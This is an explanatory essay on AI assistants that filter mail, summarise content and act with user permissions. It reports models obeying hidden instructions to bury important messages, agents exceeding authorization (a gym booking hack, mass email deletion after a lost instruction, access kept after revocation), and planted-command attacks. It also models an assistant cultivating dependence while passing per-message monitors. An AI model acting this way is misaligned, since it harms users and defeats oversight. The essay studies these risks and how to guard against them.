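We can also judge the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. If the programmer knows that her assistant removes exactly the CUDA versions that won't work, she can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't tell from the full list. But she loses the names of the incompatible versions, so each list contains information the other lacks. Emmons and colleagues therefore say that the assistant interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

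The paper proves that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. The proof resembles the argument for Good's theorem. If the assistant could send a more informative signal with the same effect on the world, it can do so without loss, because the human can discard the extra information and act as before.

That proof, though, assumes a human who will use her choices as signals to the assistant. In the example with two computers, she could make the disguised menu unnecessary by choosing the first machine to mean "I like graphics chips" and the second to mean "I don't", regardless of which one she wanted for the job. People don't do this unless they have agreed on a code. If she simply picks the machine she likes, the assistant's best response interferes at the policy level too. The same can be true if she makes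 Boltzmann errors.

Communication helps more, because an assistant that can send unlimited free messages can tell the programmer which versions work and leave the list alone. If the woman choosing a computer can also send messages, she can state her preference. When both sides can communicate, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing and the human behaves naturally. Sharing everything would also make good policies easier to compute. This supports the separable view, since an assistant with the same goal as its user can usually send messages instead of hiding information.

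But messages take time to read, as Emmons and colleagues point out, and saving time is the main reason people want a filter. Good's theorem concerns information that takes no time or effort to get, so it doesn't cover an inbox of forty emails. If the assistant explained every message it had held back, the translator would again have every message to deal with, plus the explanations. She has to leave some messages unseen, and what matters is how much she knows about the rule for choosing them.

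### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality, but only for some products, and can hide any product from her. She then chooses using the Boltzmann rule. Hiding a product with a low second quality helps her, but it may also remove the product that looked best to her.

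The experiment used 30,000 trials for each setting. If the assistant had no private information, hiding each additional product lowered the average payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding products helped. When it knew the second quality of two products and the human chose almost at random, its best policy was to hide four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for her.

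The two extremes are simple enough to calculate exactly. The table gives the average payoff when the assistant has information about two products.

| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks at random | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| She always picks the best-looking one | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

For a careful chooser, hiding one product gains about 0.02 and hiding four loses about 0.13. An assistant that mistook her for a careless one would do real damage while trying to help. These numbers come from one invented game with no human participants, so we can't use them to decide how much a real assistant should hide. But they suggest that taking over someone's choice is a good idea only if she is choosing very badly.

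### Sorting the inbox

People have good reasons to want help with email. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. The translator could spend an evening studying with that time, and she would presumably accept a few badly sorted messages in exchange.

A user may not know how many mistakes her assistant makes when sorting her mail. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) examined a system that routes one person's multilingual mail and stores a type for each message. The stored types were right 28% of the time, while always guessing the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. The sample was not representative, but weighting it to better match the real inbox lowered the 28% to 13%. The labels had come from a keyword rule and an earlier language model, and nobody noticed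 how bad they were until the study measured them. This is a problem for the calibration result, because a user may know the rule she gave her assistant and still know very little about the rule it follows.

A filter can also hide important information deliberately. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave six AI models an inbox of 20 messages and a product manager's preferences about which ones to see. In a hidden instruction, they told each model that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. They measured how much more often a model buried important messages on that topic than other important messages.

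When further instructions permitted manipulation, the difference was about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 25 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. Even with instructions never to let the topic affect its decisions, Llama showed a difference of about 20 points, while the other five models stayed below 6. Zaman and colleagues wrote the hidden instruction themselves, so the test measures whether models obey such instructions, not how often companies give them.

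To the manager, a model that hides complaints looks much like the assistant that removes incompatible software, because both produce a shorter list. Unlike the assistant, the model does this for somebody else rather than for the user, but the manager can't tell that from the messages she receives.

### Summaries and the decisions people make

A summary leaves out parts of a document, and those omissions are harder to spot than a missing email. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. The summaries shifted people's attitudes toward their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies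 they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

The researchers chose the slant, so this shows that slanted summaries can influence readers, but it doesn't show that real summaries are slanted. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries that four models wrote of news interviews and Amazon reviews when nobody asked for a slant. The summary's overall tone differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. Most changes were mild, such as a positive review becoming neutral. Depending on the model, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the Amazon summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

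In this project's best-known result, people who read AI summaries of reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The experiment had 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone. The result is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but poor evidence about the average summary. The models were also mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5, and today's best ones may well distort less.

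A better model would not necessarily fix every bias. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The summaries report themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do. A summary could report the common themes perfectly and still mislead a shopper, without anyone intending it.

### Telling people what is missing

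Emmons and colleagues suggest that developers could tell users when an assistant interferes and let them override it. Both sound easy to implement, and there is some evidence on each.

People do correct for a misleading summary, at least when they look at the original. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products for a friend. Everyone saw an AI summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first, and the researchers had edited some summaries to reverse their verdict. Summaries moved ratings by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. They had much more effect when people saw them first, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

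Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. A warning not to trust AI would probably not help these people much, because they already thought they were discounting it.

In that experiment the reviews appeared on the screen whether or not anyone asked for them. Elsewhere people have to look for more information themselves, and they seldom do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Americans for a month and found that they clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. Some of them surely had all they needed, but the summaries also seem to discourage people from looking further. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000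 users, in which the summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results and increased the number of searches that ended without a click. Adding links may not help much with understanding either. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports seven experiments in which people learned less deeply from AI summaries than from web links, even when the summaries included links.

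A folder of held messages is a weak safeguard if the translator never opens it, and telling her what is in it does more. The best test of this comes from medicine. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences in a patient's record that seem important and are missing from the AI summary. The user chooses what share of omissions the tool may miss on average, and the method sets its thresholds on past examples to stay within that limit. In a small trial with 75 reviews, clinicians working alone caught 50.4% of the omissions. With the highlights, coverage rose to 79.0% and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, so much of the gain came from the tool. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary, and this promising result needs repeating on a larger scale.

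The same study also shows that disclosure stops working when a summary heavily compresses a long document. The tool highlighted about 26% of the original sentences in short radiology reports, but between 62% and 72% in three sets of longer documents, which the summaries had compressed far more. A doctor who has to read that much might as well read the whole record. Disclosure therefore adds the most reading in the cases where a summary would be most useful. I doubt better software can remove this problem entirely, since any short summary of a long record has to omit things that somebody would consider important.

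The translator's assistant can often avoid misleading her without showing her the full messages. It could tell her, "Three personal messages held until after your exam," which takes a few seconds to read. She wouldn't know who wrote or what they wanted, but she would know the messages exist and could ask about them. Hiding them without that notice would be closer to the covert influence that many definitions of manipulation describe.

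A notice like this is reliable only if the assistant sorted the messages correctly, which the mislabelled inbox gives reason to doubt. She could check by reading a random sample of what it held back. If she would have wanted to see one in twenty of the held messages, reading twenty gives her about a 64% chance of finding at least one of those. Reading another twenty the next week raises the chance to about 87%. Something other than the assistant's judgment has to pick the sample, because otherwise the assistant would be filtering the check as well.

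## Gaining access, permissions and knowledge of the user's affairs

An assistant can sort a translator's mail only if she lets it read the mail, and it can answer her clients only if she also lets it write to them. Permissions like these can matter as much to an agent's usefulness as its intelligence. Gruber (2026), in *I’ll Wait*, compares two versions of Meta's agent, Muse. On the iPhone it runs in a sandbox, where the operating system keeps it away from the rest of the phone. The Mac version is more powerful because it can operate the whole computer.

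### Why more access helps

Each account the translator connects lets the assistant do new jobs, and some jobs need two accounts at once. To chase a late payment, it has to find the agreed date in her inbox and then check her bank account for the money. Three accounts make three possible pairs and six make fifteen, so the number of such jobs can grow faster than the number of accounts. The possible damage grows the same way, since a thief with both her email and bank logins can do more than two thieves with one each.

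How useful this access is depends on the person. Heer (2026), in *Muse Is What Meta Means by 'Personal Superintelligence'*, quotes the journalist Casey Newton's list of what Muse can do for people who connect their bank and Google accounts, such as filling out forms, making reservations and paying bills. Heer's own to-do list included watering plants and repairing things, and software could do very little of it. A freelancer who receives and delivers work by email has more to gain.

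With standing permissions, the assistant can pay small invoices while the translator sleeps instead of waiting for approval. If it remembers which clients pay late, it also doesn't need to ask whom to remind. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 that an agent becomes competent by learning from its user and from agents that assist other users. If Maes is right, much of an agent's skill comes from knowing the user's affairs. But her point about learning from other agents slightly supports the separable view, since an assistant could learn how freelancers generally deal with late payers without keeping a file on this translator.

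### Access that is needed, convenient or taken

Suppose the translator asks her assistant to pay one electricity bill. It needs to be able to make one payment of that amount. Keeping her bank login would make next month's bill easier to pay, and she might well agree to that, but that is a separate decision she hasn't made yet. If the assistant also uses her saved tax office password to look for a refund, it has taken access she never granted, even if it finds her €300.

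Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, limited an agent's access to what the task needed when he had it book a rental car. According to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), he did not give it access to his account with the rental company. That access might have made the next booking quicker, but he could get this car without it.

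Agents have also gained unauthorized access to systems in order to help their users. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's computer and accounts. *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that the agent was trying to move its user up the list. The user had no authority to permit this, because the booking system belonged to the gym.

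An agent can also keep access after the user withdraws it. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) collects complaints from early testers of Instinct, an invite-only assistant. One tester revoked its access to an inbox, but it was still bringing up messages from that inbox hours later. The assistant also refused at first to delete stored Gmail. Leftover copies that no engineer had arranged to clear would explain the lingering messages equally well as a goal of keeping them. Either way, the assistant still has the user's mail after she has withdrawn her permission.

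### Least privilege and what it costs

Security engineers' standard answer to these risks is the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires, and only until the task is done. Sullivan adapts this for ordinary users, advising them to "start narrow" and grant more as the agent earns trust. The principle has a great advantage over trying to judge an agent's character, because a missing permission limits the damage whether the agent is confused, badly trained or under an attacker's control.

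Gruber applies the principle almost as strictly as possible. He would not let a stranger use his Mac for even a minute while he watched, and he would feel uneasy letting a trusted friend use it, so he won't let an agent use it either. He might run one on a separate Mac. That would be very safe if the Mac had none of his accounts on it, but then the agent couldn't answer his mail.

Least privilege is hard to apply when no one knows in advance what a job will need. "Sort out my trip to the conference" may turn out to require a calendar, then a credit card, then a passport number. If the translator grants everything at the start, she has to guess what the agent will need, and if she grants each item as it comes up, the agent keeps stopping. Developers could have the agent propose its own limits. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) mentions a test called AuthBench, which asks coding agents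 to write least-privilege rules for file access and scores the rules for both sufficiency and tightness, and a rule can easily do well on one and badly on the other.

Permissions also tend to be broad. The News International points out that an agent that tidies an inbox needs full access to the email. Applying least privilege only at the level of whole accounts therefore does not protect the user from an agent that does the wrong thing in an account it is allowed to use.

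### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 this happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, according to the *Fortune* article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). After trying OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, Yue gave it access to her real one and told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

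TechBriefly (2026) reports that Yue lost more than 200 emails, after the agent had behaved well on the test inbox for weeks. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The likely cause was the size of the real inbox. A language model can hold only so much text at once, and when a long session fills that space, the program condenses the earlier part. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the instruction was lost in this step. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

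Yue called it a rookie mistake. Starting small was sensible, as Sullivan recommends, but the small inbox could not reveal a fault that appears only when there is too much mail. A user who trusts an agent because it did easy work well may be wrong to trust it with harder work.

Yue's limit was also only a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could lose it. Read-only access would have been enough for the job she had set, because the agent could have suggested deletions without being able to make them. It then could not have deleted the emails even if it had lost all its instructions. This would have made some extra work for Yue, who would have had to delete the rejected messages herself or grant a second permission after reading the list.

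### How often agents exceed their authorization

One case doesn't show how common this is. To measure it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuthorizationBench, described in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. It checks whether an agent stays within its authorization scope, the set of actions its user has permitted for the task. In their opening example, a milder version of Yue's case, an agent that should only make suggestions deletes a few promotional emails, and nothing important is lost. A test that looked only for harm would pass this agent, but Zhang and colleagues fail it because the user had kept the decision for herself.

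The researchers began with 44 real cases of overstepping, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers, and wrote a contract (I, C, O) for each. I is the user's instruction, C is a list of outcomes that count as finishing the job, and O is a list of actions outside the authorization. A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in C, and it oversteps if it includes at least one action in O. The researchers judge these separately, so an agent can do both or neither. They turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent.

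Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% with GLM 5.3. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

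The researchers checked that an agent could finish each task without taking any forbidden action. They left those actions technically possible, so that only the agent's own restraint prevented them. Completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95% of the tasks, though they were at opposite ends of the range for overstepping. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

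These results favour the separable view, since the agents gained nothing essential in these tasks by going too far. They may have gained convenience, because one of the pressures in the test is a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and an agent under a deadline could save time by taking the shortcut.

Most of the pressures to overstep are ordinary, such as an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about. Others come from an attacker, who plants a command or a forged approval in something the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of pressure in 87 pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack, so defending an agent against attackers leaves most of the problem unsolved. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped about as often when it caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%).

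Agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that developers should make agents ask more. An agent may ask mainly when the limit is easy to notice, and then it would probably have respected the limit anyway. The association remained after statistical adjustment for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The user in the experiment was also another language model, which always answered the agent and never tired of questions. Even if asking accounted for the whole gap, agents that asked still overstepped in about one run in seven.

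Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what she authorized in one of them, which seems too strong. They built every task around a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain an attack, so the rate for a normal day's errands is probably lower. But the test could also understate the rate, because it counts only the actions listed in O and no run was meant to last more than five minutes. An assistant that works for the translator all year will meet situations that can't arise in such a short test.

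### When agents stop to ask

An agent that asked the translator about everything would never surprise her, but it would save her little work. Pochampally's DelegationBench therefore counts both too much caution and too little as errors. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared from a folder. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a picture to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the picture permanently.

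Ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer science students supplied the human answers. Depending on the model, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of them would have gone ahead.

The students were more willing than the models to let an agent exceed its instructions. In each of 12 pairs, one version had the user request the action, such as moving a meeting, and the other had the user ask for something narrower, such as hearing about calendar conflicts. When the request was narrower, every model's willingness to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in eight of the 12 narrower versions most of them still wanted the agent to go ahead. Three students can't represent everyone, but their answers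 suggest that an agent that never exceeds its instructions will sometimes annoy people who would have welcomed the extra help.

An experiment by Pochampally helps reconcile the models' caution about scope with the overstepping in AuthorizationBench. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often when doing the tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. Unlike the questions, the tasks did not display the proposed action or mention permission, so the experiment can't identify the cause of the drop. Still, the results give developers reason to distrust a model's answers about how careful it would be.

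Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. Clear questions also helped. When the agent simply asked for permission, a plain "yes" led it to go ahead in 117 of 120 cases, but a "yes" worked less reliably when the agent had mixed the request with other questions.

Users complain much more about agents that overstep than about agents that ask too often. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work badly. Of these, 7.5% involved work outside the task, another 4.2% involved consequential actions without permission, and 1.2% involved unnecessary questions. The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate the seriousness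 of different failures on a five-point scale. Unnecessary questions scored 1.93, among the lowest, while bypassing a security control scored 4.24.

The Reddit shares are a poor measure of how often failures occur, because people seldom write a post about a mildly irritating question. Mittal and colleagues found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of their participants had experienced it. The seriousness ratings are more useful, though only 14 to 17 people rated each failure. The ratings suggest that a developer who is unsure should err on the side of asking.

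Participants expected the failures they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice. This weakens the case for granting more access as trust grows, since an agent may seem trustworthy only because its user hasn't noticed its failures. The alternative is to watch the agent closely, but one Reddit user complained that this took several times longer than doing the work alone.

### Letting users write the rules

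If models follow written rules but lose instructions given in conversation, the translator could set her rules once and have separate software enforce them. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were required for the day's goals and seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

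One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
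| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for a decision | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked significantly less than the people who approved each action, but their difference from the second group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions. Writing rules reduced interruptions but didn't reliably save time over a single day.

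The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133. They approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already been careful, though Yan's experiment doesn't test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

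Some of this approval may not have been a mistake. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84% of each group approved it. The task didn't require the call, but a person who knowingly agrees to it has given permission. Reading bank transactions and private messages is more worrying, and people with their own rules approved these actions more readily too.

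The experiment also shows roughly how much time least privilege takes. Each approval took about eight seconds, so the translator would spend less than seven minutes a day approving 50 actions. That is a small burden if she is at her desk, but an agent that stops at midnight has to wait for her until morning. "Never" rules avoid the waiting but can block too much. A ban on spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport, which the user had requested. A rule with a price limit and a list of approved companies would separate the two, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

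### Memory and the cost of leaving

Permissions control what an assistant can do from now on, but they don't remove what it has already learned. After the translator disconnects her bank account, her assistant may still know what she earns and which clients owe her money. If the company keeps copies of her data, she has to rely on it to delete them. According to The AI Downside, Instinct's terms claim a perpetual and irrevocable licence to store users' data and train on it.

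Memory can also change what an assistant does. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure in AuthorizationBench come from earlier sessions. One is an old instruction that still appears to apply after circumstances have changed. The translator might tell her assistant in May to accept every rush job because she is saving for tuition, and find it still accepting them in October, when she has paid it and needs the time to study. The other is old information that the agent relies on instead of checking the current facts. Yue's agent had the opposite problem of forgetting a limit it should have kept. A sensible design would make permissions expire unless the user renews them, but keep restrictions until she removes them.

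Detailed notes about a person help an assistant pick out users it can mislead, as in the experiments on training for approval. They also make the assistant harder to replace. Azhar observes that if these agents work, people will end up buying everything through them, and warns of a possible conflict of interest. Suppose the translator's assistant starts recommending its maker's business partners. This is a nuisance if she can leave easily, but if leaving is hard, she may put up with it.

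How long switching would take depends on how she would have to teach the replacement. Say her assistant has learned 400 small things about her work. If she could pass on each one with a yes or no, at the eight seconds that Yan's participants needed, she would spend about 53 minutes. If each took a minute to explain, she would spend nearly seven hours. A replacement that saved her two minutes a day would make up the 53 minutes in under a month and the seven hours in 200 days, which is long enough to make many people keep the assistant they have.

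This assumes she could list the 400 things, and she probably couldn't. She may have forgotten telling the assistant that one client hates phone calls, and would notice the omission only when a new assistant rang him. Developers could reduce the problem by storing what the assistant learns as plain notes that she can read, correct and take with her. Clearing the memory periodically would also weaken the tie, but she would have to teach the same assistant again. Portable notes would let her keep most of the benefit when she changes companies, but the new company would also hold her secrets, and the old one might still have its copy.

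## How reliance turns into influence: a mathematical model

One proposed way to avoid these problems is to give the assistant no passwords, so that it can only talk. It then can't pay a bill or delete an email, and the translator can ignore any answer it gives. Researchers call this approach boxing, and they call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) objects that someone who consults an assistant for years may gradually stop checking its answers. Oberman, a researcher at McGill University, built a model to work out how much power the user loses as this happens and which safeguards limit the loss.

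### Reliance as a quantity that changes

Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows its directions turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. She still wants to reach the same places, but ε (epsilon), the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, has risen. If ε is 0.3, she takes the recommended route on three trips out of ten and the route she would have chosen without advice on the other seven.

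Reliance changes after every round of advice:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here ε′ is her reliance in the next round, δ (delta) is the share of the habit that fades in one round, and η (eta) measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, while a plain answer can have an η of zero. The equation includes the factor 1 − ε because a message can add reliance only on trips where she still decides for herself.

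Suppose she follows the advice on 20% of trips, the habit fades by 5% a round (δ = 0.05), and the latest message has an η of 0.1. Her reliance becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.27. After a plain answer it would have fallen to 0.19. If every message had an η of 0.1, her reliance would settle at η/(η + δ), or two thirds. If the habit never faded, it would keep rising towards 1.

The assistant's own messages therefore change how much influence it has. A developer might measure reliance before launch, find that new users ignore most of the advice, and conclude that the product is safe. Even if that measurement is accurate, it could be out of date within two months.

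### What a person can still guarantee

The driver may be arriving sooner than ever, so it is not obvious what she has lost. Oberman defines her power as the value she can secure whatever the assistant says. In symbols:

W(ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ, ε)

Her plan for the trips on which she decides for herself is π, and the assistant's rule for choosing messages is σ. V is the total value she gets, with later rounds discounted by γ. For each plan, we assume the assistant sends the messages that hurt her most, and then we pick the plan that does best under that assumption. Her plan may depend on what has happened so far but not on the advice, and her reliance stays fixed throughout the calculation.

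In Oberman's simplest case, the user chooses each round between A, a hard task worth 1 to her, and B, an easy alternative worth 0. For the translator, A might be an evening of study and B an evening of television. Left alone, she always chooses A. The worst assistant always recommends B, so she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round, where ε is her reliance on the assistant. That is 0.53 when ε is 0.47.

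Suppose the assistant always recommends A. She studies every evening and loses nothing, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε, because she would have followed the advice just as often if it had been bad. Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee". The definition draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do.

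By this measure, anyone who trusts an excellent doctor has also lost power. This is reasonable if we read the guarantee as a measure of how exposed people are, which doesn't imply that they are worse off. Oberman also has a broader index of loss that credits the assistant for the good it actually does, and the assistant that always recommends A scores zero on it.

Oberman proves that relying more on an assistant never raises what a person can guarantee, provided that the assistant can recommend anything she might have done herself. This condition is realistic for a chatbot, which can write almost any text. It may not hold for narrower tools, such as a navigation device that can only suggest routes from a tested list. If those routes are all better than any she could find alone, relying more on the device would raise what she can guarantee.

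### When building dependence pays

The assistant in the model is rewarded for the user's approval, not for controlling her. Each round, it sends one of two messages. A plain answer is as useful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful, so it receives c less approval now. With either message, the user adds αε to her rating, because people who already defer to an assistant second-guess it less.

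A cultivating message raises reliance by η(1 − ε), starting in the next round. That is worth αη(1 − ε) in extra approval in that round, (1 − δ) times as much in the round after, and so on. With discounting, the total return is

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The message pays if this exceeds c. For a user who does not yet rely on the assistant at all, ε is zero, and rearranging gives the condition

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

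In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. A cultivating message lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1 and then raises it by at most 0.01 a round, so an assistant will send one only if it gives real weight to rounds more than ten steps away.

At γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message gains the assistant 0.19 and loses it 0.1. Each further message gains less, because the user already relies on the assistant for more of their choices. When reliance reaches about 0.47, the gain has fallen to 0.1 and the assistant stops sending them. Reliance takes 64 rounds to reach that level from zero, which is less than seven weeks if a round is one trip and the driver makes two trips every working day.

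The assistant's best plan is to send all its cultivating messages at the start. Sending one a round earlier loses 0.005 because the penalty comes sooner, but it gains another round of higher approval, worth 0.0095 with a new user. After round 64, the assistant gives only plain answers. An evaluator who examined its messages in the third month would find nothing wrong with any of them, although the user would be following nearly half of its advice automatically.

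Patience makes a large difference, as the same formulas show for other discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Cultivating messages | Final reliance | What the user can guarantee per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.92 | 14 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The assistant gains much less than the user loses. If a plain answer earns 1 point of approval, as in Oberman's example, always answering plainly is worth 20 points in total at γ = 0.95. Cultivating for 64 rounds raises this by 6%, to about 21.2, but lowers the user's guarantee by 47%. An imperfect training process might not find a gain that small, and a modest penalty would cancel it.

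The result also holds only if habits fade slowly. If reliance fades by 5% a round, the threshold rises to 0.952, and an assistant with γ = 0.95 never starts cultivating it. If reliance fades by 10% or more, no assistant starts, however patient. When cultivation is still worthwhile, the assistant may never stop, because it has to keep rebuilding the reliance that fades. Oberman computed one such case, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, in which the assistant cultivates forever and reliance settles at two thirds.

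### Checks, caps and resets

Oberman compares three safeguards that a developer might use.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open | Help it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single messages | How far one message can move behaviour | The growth of reliance over many messages | Almost none |
| Capping reliance | How much of her guarantee the person can lose | The incentive to build dependence below the cap, and harm already done | Good advice beyond the cap |
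| Resetting the relationship | The incentive, if sessions are short enough | Reliance that grows within a session, and harm already done | Memory and continuity |

A message fails the message check only if it could shift the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance, ε. She ignores all advice on the remaining 1 − ε of occasions, so no message can do this and every message passes. Lowering the limit would not solve the problem, because a flattering message can build reliance without changing her behaviour, by recommending what she already meant to do.

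This proof covers only monitors that check how far a message moves behaviour, so one that looked for flattery might do better. If it halved η to 0.005, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and at γ = 0.95 the assistant would have no reason to cultivate. But it might also push the assistant towards subtler tactics, as filtering out a model's lies about failed bookings did in the experiments on training for approval.

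A cap on ε has to come from outside the conversation. For example, a navigation app might make the driver find her own way on seven trips out of ten, which would hold ε at 0.3. Oberman proves that a cap of ε̄ limits the loss in her guarantee to ε̄/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, the most she could ever secure is 20, so a cap of 0.04 ensures only that she loses no more than 16, and the bound for a cap of 0.05 or higher does not rule out losing all of it. In the simple choice between A and B, a cap of 0.04 limits the loss to 0.8. The general bound is looser because it has to cover worlds in which one bad step spoils everything after it.

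Such worlds also show why a cap cannot undo harm. Suppose following a single piece of bad advice makes the translator give up a course that she can never rejoin. If the cap holds her reliance at 0.05 and the assistant gives this advice every round, her chance of still being enrolled after 50 rounds is about 8%.

The cap also blocks good advice as much as bad. If the recommended route saves ten minutes a trip, a driver who may follow it only 30% of the time loses an average of seven minutes a trip. The assistant in the worked example would still cultivate for about 35 rounds before reaching the cap.

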